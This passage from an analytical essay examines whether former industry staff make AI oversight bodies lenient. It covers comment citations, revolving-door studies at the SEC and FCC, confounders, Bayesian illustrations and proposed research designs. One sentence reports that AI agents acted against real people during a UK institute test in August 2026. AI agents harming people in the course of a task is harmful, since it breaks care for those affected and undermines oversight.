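They also say they did not try to measure the extent or causes of capture, and that their results do not show whether the mechanisms affected regulation. Yet they urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. A count of news articles is not enough to support that demand, although other evidence might be. For example, the investigation into access to the EU code compared companies' requests with changes in the text, which comes closer to showing influence on a rule.

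### Evidence in comments to American regulators

American agencies usually invite public comments before they issue a rule, and they must consider them. Companies could exploit this by submitting more technical material than officials can check, a tactic that the legal scholar Wendy Wagner called "information capture". *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether comments on AI fit that description. It recorded the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten federal agencies.

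The researchers started with 13,698 comments and removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. The results therefore describe longer comments, many of them from organisations. The researchers used an AI model to extract the citations and checked its work against 101 comments they had marked up by hand. The model found about 90% of the sentences that contained citations, but about 18% of the sentences it returned were wrong.

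Businesses submitted the most comments (709) but cited relatively few sources. In comments of the same length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times as many and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research papers about eight times as often as businesses, which mostly cited websites. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so companies may leave the formal legal argument to their trade associations.

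In a follow-up count of cited works, civil society groups and universities accounted for 2,448, about twice the 1,191 from businesses and trade associations. More of the research put before officials therefore came from outside industry, which is evidence against the idea that companies dominate public consultations through the volume of their sources.

The researchers also checked how often organisations cited their own work. They found that 38 of 779 commenters accounted for 55% of such citations, and these were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. In the follow-up count, universities' own work made up 40% of what they cited, compared with 16% for businesses. This contradicts a suggestion Tran and colleagues make at one point, that businesses refer to their own research most often. When businesses did cite their own work, 64% of the citations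 were to preprints, papers that had not yet been peer reviewed. For universities the figure was about 38%.

None of this shows whose evidence changed a rule. The researchers included only consultations that led to some government response, such as guidance or a report, but did not test whether the response used the evidence. Many of the consultations had not led to a regulation, so there was often no final rule to compare with the comments.

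Research on other American rules, which Tran and colleagues review, suggests that the link between comments and results is hard to predict. Early studies found little sign that business had disproportionate influence, but later work by Susan Webb Yackee and others found that it did. Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite a comment to reject it, which helps them defend the rule in court. Frequent citations of OpenAI or Google in a final AI rule would therefore be weak evidence that either company had shaped it.

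A company can also influence officials without citing anything. If a developer writes that a proposed test is impossible to carry out, officials may have to take its word, because only the company knows how its systems work. Such a comment would count as poor in evidence but might still determine the outcome. In the 2024 interviews, nine experts or groups of experts raised companies' control of information, while only one raised the flooding of officials with material. The low number of citations from businesses weakens the worry about flooding but not the one about control of information, since a company that keeps its best information to itself will naturally cite fewer sources.

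Companies also expect everyone to read their public comments. They may make different arguments when lobbying in private meetings, where nobody else can correct a misleading claim.

### From channels of influence to officials' decisions

The interviews, articles and comments show several ways industry can influence policy, but none of them links an official's background to a decision. Wei and colleagues asked experts about the behavior of companies rather than of particular officials. Birhane and colleagues recorded job changes but not what the people who changed jobs did in office. Tran and colleagues knew who wrote each comment, but not which officials read it or where those officials had worked before.

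The research weakens an assumption behind the staffing debate, that industry needs its own people in government to get its way. Experts put agenda-setting and advocacy well ahead of the revolving door as channels of influence, and neither requires a sympathetic former colleague. But a former colleague might make both more effective, because a lobbyist's argument may be more persuasive to an official who already thinks like the lobbyist. A study that counts lobbying and the revolving door as separate channels would miss this effect.

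Studies that link AI officials' past employers to their decisions are hard to find. Such a study needs many similar decisions by officials whose careers are known. Patent offices suit this better because each examiner rules on many applications. Wei and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann that looked there for a link between revolving doors and capture. Oversight of frontier AI has produced far fewer decisions, and it is often unclear who made them.

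First-hand accounts can fill part of the gap. Geoffrey Irving's essays on his time at the UK institute describe a change of mind that a count of job changes could not show. But the essays concern his views on where safety research should happen, and do not describe a case in which he was harder or easier on a developer. The former American officials who spoke to ABC News described who gave orders to the US institute's staff. Their accounts help show who controlled the institute, but not how its staff treated companies they had worked for.

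Researchers could survey staff anonymously, asking whether anyone had softened or withheld a finding, who had done so, which company the finding concerned and whether that person had worked for it. People who have left government may be freer to answer. A 2024 survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, cited by Tran and colleagues, asked what had affected their rules and found that they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. A similar survey of AI officials would be smaller, and anonymity would be harder to protect in a body with about 30 employees, such as the US institute. It would also detect pressure better than a shared outlook, because an official would probably remember a manager ordering a change, but one who sincerely agreed with a former employer might see nothing to report.

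## Whether the effect of staffing can be separated from other causes

To isolate the effect of an official's past job, researchers need many officials deciding similar cases, some from the industry and some not. Such data exist in other fields of regulation but not yet in AI oversight. Even where the data are good, studies disagree about whether officials from industry are lenient.

### Officials from industry in other fields

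*Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2021) summarises two studies of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting. Because FCC commissioners vote on cases, researchers can compare those who came from broadcasting with the rest. The two studies reached different conclusions. William Gormley found in 1979 that moves from broadcasting to the FCC were associated with more decisions in the industry's favour. In 1986, Jeffrey Cohen also examined the jobs commissioners took after leaving, and found that an industry background did little to explain their votes. Commissioners whom the industry later hired had been less supportive of it in office.

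Officials' attitudes can also differ from their conduct. *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) studied Australian nursing-home inspectors and distinguished three forms of capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with its problems in meeting standards, and lacking toughness. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes to enforcement. Identification and sympathy were associated with hopes of a future industry job, not with a past one. But neither attitudes nor careers explained much of how tough inspectors were in practice. An AI official who speaks warmly of a former employer may therefore still report its faults.

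The closest parallel to AI testing comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. *Conflicted Regulators* (Kubic, Toynbee and Silva, 2024) links the career histories of more than 250 SEC accountants, obtained through freedom of information requests, to over 19,000 reviews of companies' financial statements. Most of the accountants had worked for one of the four big accounting firms, which audit most public companies. A reviewer who had worked at Deloitte therefore had a tie to the companies Deloitte audited but not to others. The researchers could also identify errors that reviewers had missed, because companies later corrected some of the statements.

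Review teams with no tie to the company's auditor caught 32% of the known errors, compared with 16% to 19% for teams with a tie, according to McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*. The 2024 working paper had put the difference at about 30%. Teams with a tie asked fewer questions about the faulty parts of the accounts, and the company was less likely to correct those parts when they did ask. The effect faded over several years, and it was weaker for people who had held another job between the accounting firm and the SEC. Toynbee suspects that the reviewers did not realise they were being lenient. This is good evidence for the loyalty explanation, at least among accountants.

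Studies of more senior officials support the expertise account. Blann (2023), in *Does the Financial Experience of SEC Regional Directors Impact SEC Investigations?*, compared SEC regional offices as their directors changed. Directors with financial experience opened 62% more investigations than those without, or four to five more per office each year. Duchin and Wang (2024), in *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, studied the heads of 50 federal agencies from 2000 to 2022. They found that "revolving-door" heads oversaw 53% more enforcement actions a year than others, after allowing for differences between agencies and years.

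The second result is a less direct test of industry background. *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) defines a revolving-door regulator as someone who worked in the private sector both before and after heading an agency. Such a regulator may have been strict because of earlier experience or to impress a future employer.

The SEC findings are compatible with each other. A director who knows finance may open more investigations overall, while a reviewer with a tie to one accounting firm may overlook errors at that firm's clients. If AI oversight works the same way, a body staffed largely by former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees could be stricter than its peers overall and still be lenient toward particular companies.

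AI oversight has produced far fewer comparable decisions. The UK and US institutes published 14 reports on named models between 2024 and October 2026, and the public usually cannot tell who found a fault or who softened a sentence. AI oversight also has no equivalent of the corrected accounts, which gave the SEC researchers a list of errors that reviewers should have caught.

### Party and legal powers

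With so few cases, confounders are a serious problem. These are other causes that vary with staffing and could explain the outcome. They can make officials from industry look more lenient than they are, or hide real leniency. Carpenter's *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013) argues that most research on capture has shown only that decisions matched an industry's wishes, which can also happen when the industry and the public want the same thing.

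The governing party influences both who gets appointed and how much the government regulates. Duchin and Wang's revolving-door heads were more likely to be Republicans and to serve under Republican presidents. At the FCC, a commissioner's party strongly predicted votes, even allowing for the appointing president's party, according to a 2007 manuscript by Daniel Ho quoted in *Partisan Balance with Bite*. Since 2025 the Trump administration has favoured light regulation and brought investors into the White House, so a comparison with the Biden years would exaggerate how lenient the investors' backgrounds made them. This bias is probably small in Britain, since neither Conservative nor Labour governments passed a dedicated law on frontier AI.

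Differences in legal powers also make officials from industry look lenient if the measure is formal action. The AI Office, whose first head was a career Commission official, can demand information from developers, while the UK institute, several of whose technical leaders came from OpenAI or DeepMind, has no such power. Attributing differences in formal action to careers would give the Office's staff credit for powers the AI Act gives them. If the measure is published test results, officials from industry may instead look more rigorous, because publishing is one of the few tools the institutes have, while an enforcement agency has reason to keep its evidence confidential until it decides a case.

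### Access, budgets and security policy

Dependence on voluntary access may cause both industry hiring and leniency. Katic (2015), in *Antecedents and Consequences of the Revolving Door*, argues that regulators recruit from industry partly to win companies' support and partly to learn how to regulate well. Her study of 17 independent American commissions from 1887 to 2000 found evidence for both motives. She also suggests that regulators rely more on companies' voluntary participation when they are short of resources. An AI institute that needs developers' goodwill might likewise hire people whom developers trust and word its reports gently. Industry hiring and gentle reports would then occur together even if the recruits had no influence on the reports, so comparing industry-staffed institutes with others would exaggerate the effect of staffing.

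The difference in budgets between the UK and US institutes could make people from industry look more rigorous than they are. The UK institute has far more money and more leaders known to have come from frontier developers. Its longer list of reports may partly reflect the testers and computing time that money pays for. In a larger group of countries the bias might be reversed, because the poorest institutes could be the ones that rely most on industry for expertise. Counting reports or faults per evaluator would remove some of this bias, though a small team may also lack the equipment for difficult tests.

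Security policy can make officials without an industry background look lenient. The White House reportedly ordered the US institute to stop publishing while Chris Fall, who had no known tie to an AI developer, was running it. Treating the resulting lack of publications as leniency by Fall would make industry-led bodies seem less lenient by comparison than they are. Security policy also affects which models an institute criticizes. The president's instruction to evaluate Chinese models would have led the US institute to produce a lot of criticism of foreign developers under any director.

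A sudden accident can also change how strict inspectors are. Carnegie Mellon University describes a study in which inspectors were less rigorous with domestic clients than with foreign ones until a large maritime accident, after which they became disproportionately strict with the domestic clients. The more professional inspectors treated both groups alike. The UK institute's tone towards American developers became harsher in August 2026, after AI agents acted against real people during one of its tests. Henry de Zoete, a start-up investor, became director that month. At least two of the institute's three harshest reports on American models appeared under him, so a simple comparison of directors would attribute the harsher tone to an investor's appointment, although the accident may have caused it.

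### Trade, lobbying and selection

Trade pressure biases the British and European comparisons differently. The US Mission to the EU attacked the code of practice while academics were drafting it. If that pressure contributed to the weaker passages, it made the academics look more lenient than they otherwise would have, which hides part of any difference between them and people from industry. In Britain, ministers reportedly delayed a law to stay in line with the Trump administration. Treating the lack of that law as evidence that the UK institute was lenient would attribute a diplomatic decision to the institute's recruits from industry.

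Lobbying probably reduces the observed difference in leniency between officials from industry and other officials. Companies can press academics for concessions, as they did over the EU code, and they may press hardest where no former colleague holds the post. Both groups might then concede about as much, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that their backgrounds made no difference.

Companies that form ties with regulators may also differ from those that don't. Katic studied agricultural biotechnology companies and the US Department of Agriculture from 1995 to 2010, and found that companies with a history of worse regulatory results were more likely to have revolving-door ties. Comparing them with other companies would understate what they gained from the ties, because they started from a worse position. If the AI developers in most trouble with regulators also had the most former staff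 in government, comparisons between developers would have the same bias.

Officials from industry may be strict because mainly critics of the industry leave it for government, or lenient because ministers pick former executives who already favour light regulation. In either case, comparing them with other officials would misstate the effect of an industry background. Departures after hiring can also distort the comparison. Makkai and Braithwaite found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave, so a study of long-serving officials would miss some of the strictest recruits.

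Whether researchers need to control for selection depends on the question. A minister deciding whether to recruit from OpenAI wants to know how the people who would take the job would behave, whatever the reason. But to learn whether working at OpenAI changes someone's judgment, a researcher would have to compare its former staff with people who held similar views and never worked there.

Regulators may be lenient because they hope for a future job in industry, which is easy to confuse with loyalty to a past employer. *A Regulator's Career Option* (2026) summarises a study of payroll records for 22 million federal employees. The study looked at a salary threshold above which restrictions on later jobs apply. In agencies with broad powers and frequent contact with high-paying industries, an estimated 49% of regulators held their pay down to keep their options open, giving up 7.4% of what they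 could have earned. Regulators who moved through the revolving door also initiated fewer enforcement actions. Duchin and Wang found that agency heads who had worked in the private sector were more than twice as likely as others to work there afterwards. If AI officials are similar, their past jobs may explain less of any leniency than they seem to.

Nobody knows how large these biases are, so we can't assume they cancel out. Three oversight bodies provide only two independent comparisons, which is far too few to separate the effect of staffing statistically from so many other causes. Emery and Faccio could control for each agency's politics and funding in every year because their data covered 258 agencies and more than 370,000 companies.

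### An illustration with six leadership periods

Suppose an oversight body has had six leadership periods, three of them under people from industry, and an analyst ranks those three as the most lenient. There are 20 ways to choose three periods out of six, so even if leaders' backgrounds made no difference, this result would arise by chance one time in 20.

That 5% probability is the lowest that six periods can produce, and it only just reaches the threshold researchers conventionally use. If one industry-led period falls outside the three most lenient, the result no longer reaches that threshold. Nine of the 20 arrangements have exactly one such exception and one has none, so a result at least that good would arise by chance half the time. With 12 periods, six of them industry-led, at most one industry-led period falls outside the six most lenient in 37 of the 924 arrangements, or 4%.

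The real record contains much less evidence than the example. The US institute has had five distinguishable periods, and its only director from a frontier developer served for four days, if he took office at all. Even if his period had been the most lenient of the five, there would have been a one-in-five chance of that happening by luck.

The calculation also assumes that every arrangement of leaders is equally likely, but consecutive directors share staff and superiors. Fall and his successor, Arvind Raman, served under the same president and the same reported order to stop publishing, so their periods are closer to one observation than two.

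### An illustration with silence

Critics often treat an oversight body's silence about a developer's fault as a sign of capture. How much it should change someone's mind depends on how likely an independent body would be to stay silent too. Suppose, again for illustration, that an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a body is captured. The observer expects a captured body to stay silent with probability 0.9 and an independent one with probability 0.8, because the independent body also has secrets to protect and access to lose. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, gives the new probability of capture:

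(0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.45 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.53

The silence raises the observer's estimate only from 50% to about 53%. Critics and defenders of the institutes can agree on all the facts of such a case and still draw different conclusions. For example, a critic who thinks an independent body would stay silent only half the time would go from 50% to 64%.

If the silences were independent, their evidence would add up, and on the original numbers the observer would need 19 of them to reach 90%. But one White House order can suppress every report an institute would have published, in which case all the silences together provide little more evidence than a single one.

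Publication is more informative on the same assumptions. A captured body would publish a critical report with probability 0.1 and an independent one with probability 0.2, so publication would lower the observer's belief in capture from 50% to 33%. Selective silence could raise that belief. If officials criticize a former employer's rivals but spare the employer over an equally serious fault, and this is three times as likely under capture as without it, the observer's belief would rise from 50% to 75%.

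### Comparing evaluators within one body

The SEC study is a good model for AI because its reviewers all worked for one agency. Evaluators in the same body at the same time have the same government, legal powers and budget, and depend equally on developers' goodwill, so comparing them with one another largely removes those confounders.

An institute could give the same model to two teams, one of which includes someone who used to work for its developer. The test should contain faults the organisers already know about, such as ones that another institute found or that an outside expert planted in a copy of the safeguards. Organisers would assign people at random, so that managers could not send the most trusting evaluators to the friendliest companies. They could use retired models to avoid a conflict of interest in a live safety decision.

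The teams should test several developers' models. If former OpenAI staff find fewer faults than former DeepMind staff in OpenAI's models, and former DeepMind staff find fewer in Google's, one team's general lack of skill can't explain the pattern. Former employees may also know their old company's weak points better than anyone else, which could offset any loyalty. Loyalty could still affect what a team reports even when expertise helps it find faults, so researchers should record separately which faults each team found, which it reported to its managers, and how serious it considered them.

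For the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as wide as the SEC's (32% against about 17%), each kind of team would have to face roughly 140 known faults. This is feasible for an institute with more than 100 technical staff, because one evaluation can contain many faults. However, a single weak safeguard can produce a dozen related faults, which should not be counted as separate results. Detecting a smaller gap would require many more faults.

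### Records of findings and edits

Routine records would show how an institute treats developers in its ordinary work, whereas evaluators in an experiment know that someone is studying them. For each test, staff would log every fault, including those never made public, along with who found it and how serious they thought it was. They would then log each change to the report, who asked for it and why.

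Researchers could compare the first draft with the final one to see whether findings about an official's former employer disappeared more often than findings about its rivals. They could also use the log to see whether the evaluator, the director, a minister or the developer had asked for a change. This information is missing from the dispute over the US institute's silence.

Neither institute could publish such a log in full, since it would contain methods of attack and identify individual staff. An auditor with security clearance could hold the records and publish only totals. Officials might also settle sensitive changes by telephone, so the auditor would need to interview them too. The SEC researchers got career histories through freedom of information requests. Similar requests might work for the US institute, but its small staff makes privacy harder to protect.

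### Readers who do not know the drafters

Judgments of how strict a rule is can be biased too. Someone who knows that a former executive helped write a rule may look harder for loopholes in it. Researchers could remove names, dates and logos from rules and test reports, then give them in random order to readers who score each component of stringency. The readers should not know which draft of a rule came first, since those who expect later drafts to be weaker may score them that way.

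The three drafts and the final version of the EU code of practice suit such a test because they are public and cover the same subjects. At least two people should score each text. They should first practise on other rules, because readers in Birhane and colleagues' study of news articles often labelled the same article differently before they compared notes. AI specialists would recognise the code, so experts in medical or aviation regulation might make better readers. Their scores would make the measure of leniency more reliable but would not show who caused a change.

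### Changes in employment rules

A change in the rules on officials' later employment can help identify causes. ProMarket's *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023) reports that the SEC was exempt from the federal pay-linked restriction on later employment until 2013, and that its staff began keeping their pay below the threshold that triggers it only in 2014. This timing makes it hard to attribute the staff's behaviour to a lasting feature of the agency. Duchin and Wang also cite a 2022 study that found SEC lawyers filed more enforcement actions once they faced stricter restrictions.

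A government could create a similar test by barring new evaluators from work on a former employer's models for their first two years. Researchers would compare how those companies' models fared before and after the change, using other developers' models to account for general trends. The SEC seems to have kept new reviewers away from their old firms' clients only briefly. A reviewer's chance of getting such a case rose from 3% in the first year to 25% by the second.

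None of these designs would show much about directors, because each body has only one director at a time. Blann could study directors because the SEC has many regional offices doing similar work. A comparable study of AI oversight would need institutes in a dozen or more countries to test similar models and keep records in the same format.
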